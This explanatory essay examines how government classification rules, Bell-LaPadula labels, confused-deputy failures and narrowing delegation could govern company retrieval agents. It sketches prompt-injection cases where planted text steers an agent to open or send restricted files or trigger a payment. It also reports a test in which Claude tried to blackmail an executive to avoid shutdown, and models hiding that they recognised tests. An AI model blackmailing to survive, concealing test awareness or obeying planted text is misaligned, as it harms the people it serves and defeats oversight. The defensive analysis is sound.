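# Need-to-know rules and compartments for AI agents that search company data

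## How classified information is controlled and how a retrieval agent works

Governments control access to secrets by marking each document with a sensitivity level, vetting the people who will handle such documents, and deciding for each task which of those people need which documents. They also place the most sensitive subjects in compartments, which are closed even to highly trusted staff who do not work on those subjects. Many companies use a lighter version of this scheme, with marks such as Internal or Confidential on their files.

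Companies now also run retrieval agents, which are language models that search an organization's data, read what they find, and answer or act on it. An employee types a question in ordinary words, and the agent searches mail, files, calendars and databases to answer it. Can rules written for cleared people who read marked documents also govern such an agent? Those rules depend on a reader who opens documents one at a time and whom the government has vetted and trained and can punish. An agent takes in passages from dozens of documents within seconds, for whoever asks, and many of those documents may be unmarked.

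The United States publishes its rules in full and in exact terms, which makes its system a good one to test against agents.

### The United States classification system

American presidents have set most of the rules for classified information by executive order since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Congress has added statutes on particular points, such as penalties for disclosing codes. The order now in force is Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, wrote the binding instructions for carrying it out, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Classified National Security Information* (2010).

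The order has three levels of sensitivity, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorized disclosure. Confidential applies to damage to the national security, Secret to serious damage, and Top Secret to exceptionally grave damage. The official who picks the level must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about which of two levels applies must choose the lower one, and one who has significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all must leave it unclassified. A company that copies these levels has to define its own kind of harm, because damage to the national security is not a usable standard for classifying a salary file.

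A person may have access to classified information only if an agency head or delegate has found them eligible, they have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The finding of eligibility corresponds to a clearance, which means that the organization may trust the person with information up to a given level. Need-to-know is narrower, and a clearance doesn't establish it. Obama's executive order defines it as a determination that the recipient "requires access to specific classified information" for a lawful and authorized governmental function. The company equivalent is a decision that a particular person requires particular information for an assigned task. The order also defines access broadly, to include the mere "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of the information. On that reading, anyone who can put questions to an agent already has access to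 whatever it would reveal, even if they never ask for it.

A compartment is a named body of information open only to people who have been admitted to it, whatever their clearance. Its nearest match in the order is the special access program, which sets stricter requirements for a specific class of information than are normal for its classification level. Unless the President authorizes otherwise, only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create one. They need either a statute that requires the program or a specific finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria would not protect it. The number of people with access should be reasonably small, and the agency head must review each program every year. Under the order, officials must keep the number of programs to an absolute minimum.

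Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. Only officials authorized in writing may make it. The information must be owned or controlled by the government and fall into one of eight subject categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and cryptology. The official marks the document with the classification level, their name or personal identifier, the reason for classification, and a date or event for declassification. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each portion, ordinarily a paragraph, also gets its own symbol, such as (S) for Secret or (U) for Unclassified, and the whole document is marked with the highest level of any portion.

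Derivative classification means marking a new document according to the marked sources it draws on. The order applies the term to incorporating, paraphrasing, restating or "generating in new form" information that is already classified, which fairly describes what a language model does with the text it retrieves. The person who does this needs no original classification authority but must carry the markings forward, list the sources, and apply the longest protection period among them. The Code of Federal Regulations also covers pages that a computer assembles on request, such as database query results. If the system cannot work out the true marking, the page should by default take the highest level found in the database. It must carry a warning, and nobody may use it as a source for further derivative classification.

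Declassification is a deliberate decision to lower or remove a label so that more people may read the information, though the order calls a change to a lower level "downgrading". Officials usually decide in advance by setting an expiry date ten years away, or up to 25 if necessary. Later stages include scheduled reviews, reviews on request and the automatic release of old records. Secrets leaked to a newspaper stay classified because a leak is not a decision to declassify. Agencies spend little on declassification. The Congressional Research Service gives an estimate of $44.7 million for fiscal year 2009, half a percent of the $8.8 billion total cost of classification. Both figures exclude the intelligence agencies.

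### Labels and the two Bell-LaPadula rules

In the 1970s, after people with different clearances had begun to share the same computer, researchers expressed these rules mathematically. The central concept is the label, which consists of a level and a set of compartments. A label is attached to each document and person. When an agent is involved, labels are also attached to the text the model reads and the answer it writes.

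A fictional manufacturer will serve as the example. Its four classification levels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. (Confidential is the lowest level in the American system but the second highest here.) Its three compartments are DEAL for purchases and sales of businesses, HR for personnel matters, and LEGAL for disputes and legal advice. A file on next year's pay review might carry the label ⟨Confidential, {HR}⟩. The canteen menu carries ⟨Public, ∅⟩, where ∅ is the empty set, meaning no compartments.

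One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. Bellovin (2005), in lecture slides on the subject, gives the condition as a formula, which in slightly different letters reads:

⟨L₁, C₁⟩ ≥ ⟨L₂, C₂⟩ if and only if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

The sign ⊇ means "contains every member of". Because the level and compartment conditions must both hold, some pairs of labels have no order between them. ⟨Restricted, {DEAL}⟩ does not dominate ⟨Confidential, {HR}⟩ because it lacks HR. ⟨Confidential, {HR}⟩ does not dominate ⟨Restricted, {DEAL}⟩ because its level is lower and it lacks DEAL. If two people hold these labels, neither has a higher clearance than the other.

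Each added compartment doubles the number of possible labels. Three compartments allow 2³ = 8 different sets, so the manufacturer with its four levels has 32 possible labels. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes a military scheme from earlier work with four levels and eight compartments (Sandhu calls a single compartment a "category"). The scheme used 21 of its 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible labels, and none of the 21 attached a compartment to anything below Secret. An organization can evidently run such a system with few labels, provided that somebody decides which ones to use.

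Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, reported the first results of the research behind the best-known model of this kind. In the simplified form that Sandhu gives, the model that bears their names has two rules:

- No reading up: a reader may read a document only if the reader's label dominates the document's label.
- No writing down: a program may write to a document only if the document's label dominates the program's label.

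The pay review file is labelled ⟨Confidential, {HR}⟩. The rule lets the head of personnel, whose label is ⟨Restricted, {HR, LEGAL}⟩, read it because Restricted is at least as high as Confidential and {HR, LEGAL} contains HR. The rule forbids a finance manager with the label ⟨Restricted, {DEAL}⟩ from reading the same file. The manager's level is high enough, but {DEAL} does not contain HR. The read is forbidden even though this manager may see acquisition papers that rank above the pay review.

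The model requires a second check in addition to the label test. In an office system, this is usually an access control list, which is attached to a document and lists the people and groups who may open it. The document's owner can change this list at will, but only a security officer can change the labels.

Documents need labels as well as access lists because a file's list does not protect copies of the file. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick edits his documents with a program from Harry, which secretly copies whatever Dick opens into a new file and puts Harry on that file's list. Harry can then read the copy, even though Dick has done nothing wrong and every list has worked as designed. Labels prevent this if Tom's file is Secret, Tom and Dick hold Secret clearances, and Harry holds none. The program has to run at Secret to read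 the file, so anything it then writes must also be Secret, and Harry cannot read it. If Harry also held a Secret clearance, these rules would not help, and Tom would need a compartment.

A retrieval agent is vulnerable to a newer version of Harry's trick. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, covers work on prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or a tool takes over the agent and makes it send out what it sees. The attacker no longer has to supply the program, because a sentence in a file that the agent will retrieve may be enough.

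The ban on writing down applies to programs but not to people. A person with a Secret clearance may write an unclassified memo because the system trusts people to leave the secrets out. In Sandhu's terms an agent is a program in execution on behalf of a user, and his argument for distrusting programs fits it well. He writes that where nobody knows what a program does with its inputs, one must assume the worst, which is that everything it has read may flow into everything it writes. Anyone who wonders which retrieved passages shaped a language model's answer is in much the same position. Under this assumption, an agent that has read one Restricted passage may then post nothing to an Internal channel, not even the date of the next meeting. The security model's solution is to run the same program at a lower label from the start. A user with a Secret clearance who wants to write an unclassified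 document logs in at the unclassified level and cannot see any secrets in that session.

The rules also leave gaps that their designers knew about. A Secret program can signal to an unclassified one by taking up and releasing large amounts of memory, which the unclassified program can detect without reading any file. Sandhu treats such covert channels as an engineering problem outside the model.

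Systems that follow this approach use information-flow control, which tracks labels as data is combined and blocks outputs that would reach someone not entitled to them. A result made from several sources gets the lowest label that dominates all of theirs. Ordinary access control only checks whether a reader may open each document, while information-flow control also restricts where the contents can go afterward. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend it to any builder who can adopt only one advanced safeguard, because in their comparison it is the only mechanism that covers both leaks from combining pieces of information and deductions drawn over a session. They compare what each mechanism can address, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of leaks in working systems would be.

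### One question, from the index to the agent's memory

A production planner at the manufacturer has the label ⟨Internal, ∅⟩. She asks the company's agent which maintenance visits to expect for the presses at her plant in March.

Before she typed anything, an indexing program had gone through the company's files and built a searchable index of them. According to Microsoft's *Semantic index for Copilot*, Microsoft automatically builds such an index for customers of its Copilot assistant, covering the whole organization and drawing on the text files in SharePoint Online, the company's document store. This kind of index includes the board's papers as well as the canteen menus, because otherwise board members could not use it to search their own papers.

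While indexing, the program splits each document into passages, perhaps a few paragraphs each, so that a search for one clause doesn't return a whole contract. It then converts every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If a document is marked only on its cover page, the other passages lose the mark unless the program copies it onto each one. The American practice of marking every paragraph separately would hold up much better when documents are split.

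The search also turns the planner's question into an embedding and looks for the passages nearest to it, so meaning matters more than exact words. In Microsoft's example, a search treats "elated", "excited" and "amazed" as neighbors. In the same way, a search for "maintenance visits" will find a "service contract". The agent can reword the planner's question and search more than once. It reasons about the goal, takes an action such as a search, looks at the result, and repeats this loop until it considers the task done. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the more independently an agent works, the less of this process a user can observe. The planner sees her question and the answer, but not the four or five queries in between.

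Suppose the search finds three passages. One comes from the service contract for the presses, one from last year's maintenance calendar, and one from a Restricted memo that happens to mention both the presses and March.

The permission filter then drops every passage from a document that the planner could not open herself, including the memo. Microsoft's index returns a result only if the user already has access to the content, and Microsoft promises that Copilot as a whole will show users only data they have at least permission to view. This protection is real, but it depends entirely on the access control lists being right. Oversharing occurs when permissions let more people open a document than its owner intended. If someone had saved the memo in a folder open to all staff, the filter would have let it through. A person might work there for ten years without coming across that folder,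 but the agent would find the passage because it matches the question.

The filter also protects only the results, so an index over Restricted files needs its own protection. The index still holds data derived from every document, and Lahjouji and Colaco list two ways it can leak information. An attacker can reconstruct text from embeddings, and the scores that rank passages can reveal whether the index contains a given document.

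The two remaining passages go into the context, which is all the text the model has available when it produces an answer. The context also includes the planner's question, the company's standing instructions and the earlier part of the conversation. Nothing in the ordinary working of a language model enforces the boundaries between documents in the context, so the model can combine a date from one passage with a name from another.

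The agent answers that there are no visits in March because the service contract ends on the last day of February. The audience for an agent's output is everyone who will be able to read it. In a private chat, that is only the planner. If she asks in a channel shared with forty colleagues and two outside contractors, the audience also includes all of them, although the permission filter has checked only the planner's permissions.

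Finally, the agent may store a note, such as one saying that the plant has no press maintenance from March on. This saves work when the subject comes up again, but the note is a new document that nobody has marked, and it may no longer be linked to the access control lists of its sources. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that what an agent writes to memory in one session can surface in another, to a different user.

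Older chatbots only answered questions, so an organization could put one check on the final answer. An agent can give information away before that check runs, in the queries it writes, the results it handles, the requests it sends to other programs and the messages it exchanges with other agents.

### The asker's permissions or the agent's own

In the planner's case, the permission filter checked her permissions, which is one of two common arrangements. Microsoft's identity service, the software that establishes who or what is asking for access, supports both.

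An agent can work on behalf of a user. It receives a token, a piece of data that confirms the user's identity, and exchanges it for permission to act as that user. Microsoft gives customer support assistants and research helpers as typical examples. What the agent can retrieve then depends on who is asking. The planner gets nothing classified above Internal, while the head of personnel, asking the same agent the same question, gets passages from HR files.

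An agent can also have its own account, with separate credentials and a fixed set of permissions. This suits work that no particular person has requested, such as watching network logs at night or running scheduled maintenance. It becomes a problem when people can ask the agent questions. If the manufacturer gave such an agent the label ⟨Restricted, {DEAL, HR, LEGAL}⟩ so that it could be useful to everyone, the planner's question would reach the Restricted memo. The filter would let the memo through because the agent may read it, and only a check on the answer could still protect it.

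Acting for the user is the safer choice for reading single documents, but it can still give the agent broad access. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that agents often hold broader permissions than any one task requires, so a misled agent can reach far more than the request called for. The planner needed only two Internal files, but an agent acting for her can open any of the thousands she is allowed to see.

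### The plant that will close in February

The memo that the filter removed says that the planner's plant will close in February. The board has made the decision but has not yet told the staff. The memo is labeled ⟨Restricted, {HR, LEGAL}⟩ because the closure means dismissals, which bring legal duties. About fifteen people have access to it. All of them have the clearance, belong to both compartments and need the information for a task, so the company has protected its secret correctly under the government system's rules.

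A closure takes preparation, though, and preparation leaves records. Four of them carry the label ⟨Internal, ∅⟩, and any employee may open them.

| Trace | Where the company keeps it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All job openings at the plant are on pause | Recruiting system | A hiring freeze to save money |
| The company has given notice on the lease of the plant's warehouse, to end in February | Facilities folder | A move to cheaper storage |
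| Managers at the plant have calendar holds with an outplacement firm, which helps dismissed employees find new work | Shared calendars | A few departures, or a sales pitch |
| The company has cancelled the service contract for the presses from the end of February | Purchasing database | A change of supplier |

None of the four people who filed these records made a mistake. Recruiters need to know that the openings are paused, and the warehouse crew needs to know when to clear the building. Most of the four have never heard of the closure, so they could hardly have marked the records to protect it.

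Together, though, the four records raise two distinct problems. The first is aggregation, in which a collection is more sensitive than any item in it, as a folder containing all four records would be. American officials may classify such a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association that itself meets the standards for classification. The second is inference, which means deducing a protected fact from permitted ones. Someone could deduce from the four records that the plant will close in February, even if nobody had gathered them in a folder.

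Puzzled by the answer about the presses, the planner asks the agent whether anything else is due to change at the plant in February. The agent searches with her permissions and finds the lease notice, the paused openings, the calendar holds and the contract. Her label dominates the label of each, so she may read them all. The agent runs at Internal and writes its reply at Internal, so it does not break the rule against writing down to a lower label. It answers that these changes, taken together, suggest that the plant is about to close. An employee could always have worked this out by hand, but would have needed an existing suspicion and the patience to search four separate systems.

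## Whose clearance an agent should work under

The planner's agent searched with her permissions, so it could read only what she was cleared to read. A company could instead give the agent its own clearance, as if it were an employee. Whether that makes sense depends on what a clearance certifies.

### What a clearance certifies

Before someone gets an American security clearance, investigators look into their past and officials judge the findings against common guidelines. The person also signs a nondisclosure agreement. Anyone who breaks it can lose the clearance and the job, and in serious cases go to prison. The checks continue after the clearance is granted. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) mentions continuous vetting of the workforce and monitoring of user activity on all classified networks.

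Private companies can copy much of this for their staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for AI companies that guard valuable models, has five tiers of vetting, from baseline checks to verified interviews with the candidate and their references. Staff obligations also increase with the tier, from an ordinary nondisclosure agreement to restrictions that continue after the person leaves.

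The investigation is the part of the clearance process with the closest counterpart for a model. An organization can test how the model behaves. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) points out that the organization can also go further than any investigator of people by studying the model's training data, examining its internal activity, and pausing or copying it to question it at scale.

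AI agents have no equivalent of the nondisclosure agreement. A company can instruct a model to keep something confidential, and the model can reply that it will, but the exchange binds nobody. An administrator can cut off an agent's access to prevent further harm, but the prospect of losing access doesn't deter a model as prison deters a clerk. A penalty could deter only the people who built or deployed the agent.

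### The argument that nobody can clear an agent

The case against giving an agent a clearance runs as follows:

1. A clearance is a prediction about how one individual will handle secrets, and officials base it largely on that individual's past conduct.
2. Past conduct is a poor guide to an agent, because what a model does depends on the text in its context. One planted sentence can redirect an agent that behaved well in every earlier session.
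3. When a person is tempted, the signed agreement and the threat of punishment are reasons to resist. Neither has a hold on a model.
4. An organization therefore has no basis for trusting an agent's discretion with secrets up to a given level, which is what a clearance would mean.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) turn into a test in *Delegation Without Trust*. They call a system of agents well governed only if an agent cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, even when an attacker fully controls its output. No clearance for people meets that standard, because a cleared officer would give away everything within reach if a foreign intelligence service dictated the officer's every move.

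That comparison also supports the opposing view, that testing, monitoring and approval of the whole system can substitute for a clearance. Governments have never been able to inspect people's thoughts either. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from within the FBI for more than two decades, and Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs at the CIA while living far beyond his visible means. Graves concludes from such cases that agencies should recheck a model periodically, as they reinvestigate cleared officers. She proposes that a counterintelligence officer review which datasets each agent accessed and whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high.

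In a memo, Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, which studies misbehavior in AI models, start from the official idea of an insider. An insider has authorized access and can use it to do harm, intentionally or not. A model on a classified network meets both conditions, but most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel" and may not cover it. They recommend adversarial tests in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring that can block an action, and controls that prevent harm even when a model has evaded the tests and monitoring. They also recommend a list of behaviors that disqualify a model from access.

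Good behavior in such tests is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional firm's email, and Claude tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Most of the 16 models that Anthropic then tested showed some propensity to do the same. By May 2026 the company reported a rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Graves also describes an Anthropic tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into words, and its output suggested that two other Claude models recognized tests more often than they acknowledged in their written answers.

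The reply does show that an organization can have grounds for giving an agent access to its secrets. Those grounds don't justify a clearance, though, because the tests cover one model with particular tools, instructions, data and safeguards. They also don't justify exempting the agent, as cleared people are exempted, from the ban on writing down (putting information where people with a lower clearance can read it), because planted text can redirect the agent.

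### Accrediting a system instead

Governments already have a way to approve such an arrangement as a whole. The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems* (1988) defines accreditation as a formal declaration that a computer system may operate in a particular security mode with prescribed safeguards. Evaluators certify how far the system meets its security requirements. A designated official then decides whether to accept the safeguards, and signing the statement makes that official responsible.

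DCSA (2020), the agency that oversees security at American defense contractors, now calls the process assessment and authorization. The contractor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) still cover employees' access and information system security in separate sections.

A clearance settles whether the government may trust a particular person with Secret papers, while an accreditation settles whether a particular machine protects those papers well enough when set up in a certain way for a certain group of users. Accreditation also gives an agent the accountable person it otherwise lacks.

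An accreditation easily becomes outdated. Under the 1988 directive, officials had to reaccredit a system before any change that affected its safeguards went into operation, and at least every three years. A company that followed this rule would need a new review whenever a new model or database connection affected the agent's safeguards.

The directive defines four modes, based on how much of the system's data every user is entitled to see. It calls the compartmented mode "partitioned". The manufacturer could run an agent in any of the four.

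| Mode | What the users are entitled to | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Every user has the clearance, the admission to compartments and the need-to-know for all the data | An agent that searches only the closure file, for the fifteen people working on the closure |
| System-high | Every user has the clearance and the admissions for all the data, but not necessarily the need-to-know | An agent for the personnel department, whose staff each handle different cases |
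| Compartmented | Every user has the clearance for all the data, but not necessarily the admissions or the need-to-know | An agent for directors cleared to Restricted, only some of whom belong to DEAL |
| Multilevel | Some users lack the clearance or the admissions for some of the data | One agent for the whole company |

According to the *system high mode* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, officials have listed this and related terms for deletion. But the modes still help identify what kind of system a company has built.

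A company-wide agent is in effect a multilevel system because its index covers Restricted memos and its users include people cleared only for Internal files. Under the 1988 directive, people who receive output are also users if no responsible person has reviewed it for content or classification. When the planner asks her question in the shared channel, the forty colleagues and two outside contractors who can read the answer are therefore users too.

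The directive measures the danger with a risk index. If the least cleared user's rating, Rmin, is lower than the rating of the most sensitive data, Rmax, then:

risk index = Rmax − Rmin

A Secret clearance rates 3 and Top Secret data without compartments rates 5, so the index is the difference, 2. If the system also admits uncleared users, who rate 0, the index rises to 5. The directive classes an index of 5 or more as beyond the computer security technology of the time. A manufacturer can't use these exact ratings, but adding two outside contractors to one of its channels can likewise raise the risk, even if nobody adds secret information.

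### What the American notice on AI requires

ISOO, the office that issues the binding instructions for classified information, has also treated AI as a question of which systems to approve. In Notice 2026-01, dated March 30, it told agencies that the existing executive orders and regulations apply in full to classified and controlled unclassified information on AI systems (ISOO, 2026). Controlled unclassified information is material that the law protects but that isn't secret enough to classify.

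The notice forbids staff to enter either kind of information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments that lack the accreditation or protection the information requires. Agencies should have their information, security and classification officials assess each system together, and should update their policies.

To help with that assessment, ISOO distinguishes three types of system. An open system takes in new outside information and may change its behavior as a result. A closed system keeps the same logic until its developers or administrators change it, and its output is largely predictable. A one-way system ("asymmetric" in the notice) takes in outside information but keeps what users tell it within their session or a boundary the administrator sets.

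A retrieval agent fits these types poorly. Its model may stay fixed for months while its index takes in new files every hour, so the same question can get a different answer later the same day. The types also mainly concern learning and leaks to the outside, but an agent with no internet access can still tell one employee what only another should know.

ISOO's notice does not mention need-to-know or sensitive compilations. The rules on both remain in force, because the notice applies the existing rules in full, but agencies have to work out how an agent inside an accredited system should follow them. Accreditation can establish that Secret files may be on the system, but not which of them the agent should open for the current user.

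### The deputy with two masters

The simplest answer is to let the agent open everything. Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the American intelligence agencies, described the appeal of this at a conference in August 2026. He contrasted least privilege, giving users only the access they need, with giving an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently", according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026). Cossa said the government had no unified identity system across agencies for controlling such agents. His office planned to start testing one in the fall.

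Broad access can lead to a failure known as the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority to do something for a person who lacks that authority. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, which Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so it could record usage statistics, but the company's billing records were also there. When a customer named the billing file for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

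The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler drawing on two sources of authority, its own for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, with no way to indicate to the system which one it was using. His remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, but did not have one.

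*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the same failure as a condition on permissions. Let R be the set of all permitted pairs of a reader and a resource. An agent that opens a resource for a user is a confused deputy when

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for all employee salaries. The user isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers.

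The problem is harder for agents than it was for the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that authority is spread over people, programs and services. The harmful request may also arrive inside an email or a document, whereas Hardy's customer had to type the name of the billing file.

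### The plant closure under three designs

One option is to give the agent its own account, with access to every level and compartment. When the planner asks what else is due to change at the plant in February, the agent reads the closure memo and tells her that the plant will close, the same kind of leak as in the salary case. The company can instruct the model to withhold Restricted information from people without the clearance, but it would then be relying on the model's discretion, which nobody has been able to certify.

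In the second design, the agent has exactly the planner's permissions. It cannot read the memo, and it cannot be a confused deputy as in the salary case, because it has no authority that she lacks. However, it still finds the four Internal records and infers the closure from them.

This design also puts people with high clearances at risk. If the head of personnel asks for a summary of supplier brochures, and one brochure contains planted instructions to open the closure memo, the agent can do so on her authority. A permission check won't flag this, because she is allowed to read the memo. But she never asked for it, and the planted instructions may also tell the agent to send it elsewhere.

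The third design limits the agent to the overlap between what the asker may open and what the company has granted the agent. If U is the set of documents open to the user and G the set covered by the grant, the agent may open only

U ∩ G

Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes this overlap as the effective permission of any application that acts for a user. The third design limits the agent more than the second only if G excludes something in U. If an administrator grants the agent every file in the company, U ∩ G equals U and the two designs are the same. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a narrower arrangement in which a grant for a task passes on only part of the user's authority, under stated conditions and within the organization's policy.

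If the grant for the planner's maintenance question covers only the purchasing database and the maintenance calendar, the agent sees that the service contract ends in February, but not the paused openings, the lease notice or the outplacement firm. From the contract date alone, the natural guess is that the company is changing suppliers. Limited grants also make the head of personnel safer, because a grant to read supplier brochures doesn't include the closure memo.

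This protection is limited. The planner's second question was about any change at the plant, so a grant broad enough to answer it properly would cover all four records. She could also ask four narrow questions and combine the answers herself. The overlap is still the best default of the three designs, because it never gives the agent more access than the asker's full permissions would and often gives much less.

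Letting an agent work under a user's clearance works best when the agent keeps its own identity. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the internet standard for swapping one access token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates a user, the system that receives its token can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the agent and the user. A file store can then apply a separate limit to the agent, and an auditor can later tell the agent's searches from the user's.

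### When agents delegate to other agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents, and limits can be lost when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case in which a user lets an agent summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without including the user's read-only limit. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment service cannot detect the problem and processes the payment.

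The second agent seldom questions such a request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to training, which generally does not teach models to doubt the authority of whoever sends them instructions. An agent that lacks a permission can therefore bypass the restriction by asking an agent that has the permission.

The remedy is to let each handover narrow the authority and never widen it, which engineers call attenuation. If the agents along a chain receive the grants G₁, G₂ and so on, the last of them may open only

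U ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

Intersecting one set of permissions with another can never enlarge it. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that enforce this cryptographically. A model may still choose the wrong limits for the first grant, but later agents cannot remove them.

Common agent software doesn't narrow delegated authority by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of these three frameworks for building agents had built-in limits on delegated authority. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, restricts each access token to one server but does not narrow authority at each handover.

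The two researchers then built a broker, a program that checks every tool call outside the model. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent with ordinary credentials could perform all 8,100 actions in the test environment. With the broker, the average was 1.5. Both researchers work for a company that sells this kind of product, and the large reduction follows almost directly from the small tasks that the simulation assigned. The speed is more informative. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so delay is no reason to leave any call unchecked. The broker depends on knowing which program is calling, and an attacker who could present the victim's identity was able to use a stolen token.

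Keeping a record of the chain is a separate problem. Jones's standard lets a token list the earlier agents, but these entries are "informational only", as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate the chain, so their draft proposes a way to do both.

An agent's authority can also widen by accident. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a commercial AI platform that was supposed to confine each session to one shared workspace. When the confinement failed, the software silently continued with the user's wider, general access. Another part of the platform reported success even though the confinement had failed. Neither case involved an attacker. The engineers fixed both faults by making the request fail whenever the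 confinement did. Tallam works for an AI vendor and draws on a single platform, but other systems probably share the fault because engineers commonly design software to fall back to a working state.

The planner's agent at the manufacturer might divide her question about February among four other agents, for recruiting, facilities, calendars and purchasing. If the recruiting agent has its own account with access to HR and LEGAL files at the Restricted level, the lead agent can ask it why the openings are on pause, and the recruiting agent can read the closure memo and explain. The planner's permissions keep the lead agent from opening the memo, but they don't limit what the recruiting agent can read through its own account.

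When permissions narrow at every step, the recruiting agent can open only what the planner may open, and only for its part of the task. It reports only the pause. The other three agents report the lease notice, the calendar holds and the cancelled contract. All four answers go to the lead agent, whose grant had to cover every part of the question, and it concludes that the plant is about to close. According to Tallam, there is no general solution yet for deciding whether a user may see such a combined result, even when every agent in the chain was allowed to read what it read.

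## Keeping compartments apart in retrieval, memory and training

All users of a company-wide agent share its index, memory, caches and model. Permissions control which documents the agent opens for each user, but a secret can still pass between users through these shared parts.

### What separation requires

A compartment is separate if nothing in it can affect what someone outside it sees. Computer scientists call this condition noninterference. Let D be the company's whole collection of documents and A(q, u, D) the answer when user u asks question q. Take a second collection, D′, that differs from D only in documents that u may not open. Separation requires that

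A(q, u, D) = A(q, u, D′)

A model may word its answer differently each time, so each possible answer must have the same probability on both sides. The answer also includes everything else the user can observe, such as the number of search results and the time the agent takes.

The manufacturer could test this by asking the planner's question twice, once with the closure memo in the files and once after deleting it. If the planner could tell the two runs apart, information about the memo would have leaked, even if none of its text reached her. The condition applies in only one direction, since Internal files are allowed to affect what the head of personnel sees.

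Keeping compartments apart does not stop the planner from inferring the closure. The four Internal records that point to it remain after the company deletes the memo, so the agent reaches the same conclusion in both runs.

### Separate indexes or one filtered index

A company can keep compartments apart in search by building a separate index for each label and searching only the indexes whose labels the user's label dominates. A document closed to the user then cannot affect the results, because it isn't in any of the indexes searched.

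Keeping a separate index for each label is difficult because there can be many labels. The manufacturer has only 32 possible labels, but with 20 compartments instead of three it would have 4 × 2²⁰ = 4,194,304. A company needs indexes only for the labels it uses, which may be few, as in the military scheme that Sandhu described, but even a modest number is awkward. The closure memo needs an index for documents that are in both HR and LEGAL, because people admitted to only one must not find it. The head of personnel's label dominates 16 labels, so the software might have to run 16 searches to answer one question from her, then merge the results. Access control lists divide the documents further, because two documents with the same label can have different lists.

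Most companies will therefore want one index with a permission filter, and the filter can run before or after the search. Suppose it runs afterwards. The planner searches for "plant closure", and the software ranks every passage in the index and takes the ten best. Seven come from Restricted files and three from Internal ones. The filter drops the seven, so she gets three results.

The company has thousands of Internal passages, and this kind of search returns the ten nearest passages however poor the match, so the planner should have received ten. Because she received three, she can tell that seven hidden passages matched her words better than the next Internal passage did. She repeats the search with the name of each plant. If only her own plant's name produces a short list, she knows which plant the hidden passages are about. An agent that runs the searches for her can give her the same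 clue by saying it found unusually few passages.

The software could keep fetching passages until it has ten that the user is allowed to see. That hides how many passages were withheld, but the search takes longer when more hidden passages match, and a patient user can measure the delay. If the software instead fetches a fixed batch of 50 and filters it, the user gets fewer than ten results whenever more than 40 are hidden, which again reveals that some were withheld.

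If the filter runs before the search, the software ranks only the passages that the planner may open. She gets the same ten results whether or not the memo exists, provided that the ranking also ignores closed documents. Many search engines combine embeddings with word matching, which gives rare words more weight. A common formula for the weight of a word that occurs in n of N documents is

weight = log₁₀(N ÷ n)

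Suppose the closure has the code name Heron, which is also the name of a meeting room. If the company has 100,000 documents and only 10 Internal files about the room contain the word, its weight is 4. If 990 Restricted files about the closure also contain it, the weight falls to 2. A search for "Heron projector" may then list the same Internal files in a different order. The software can avoid this by counting only documents the user is permitted to see, or only documents open to all staff. Large embedding indexes can have a related problem. Many save time by following links between neighboring passages, and a hidden passage on the route can affect which permitted passages the search reaches.

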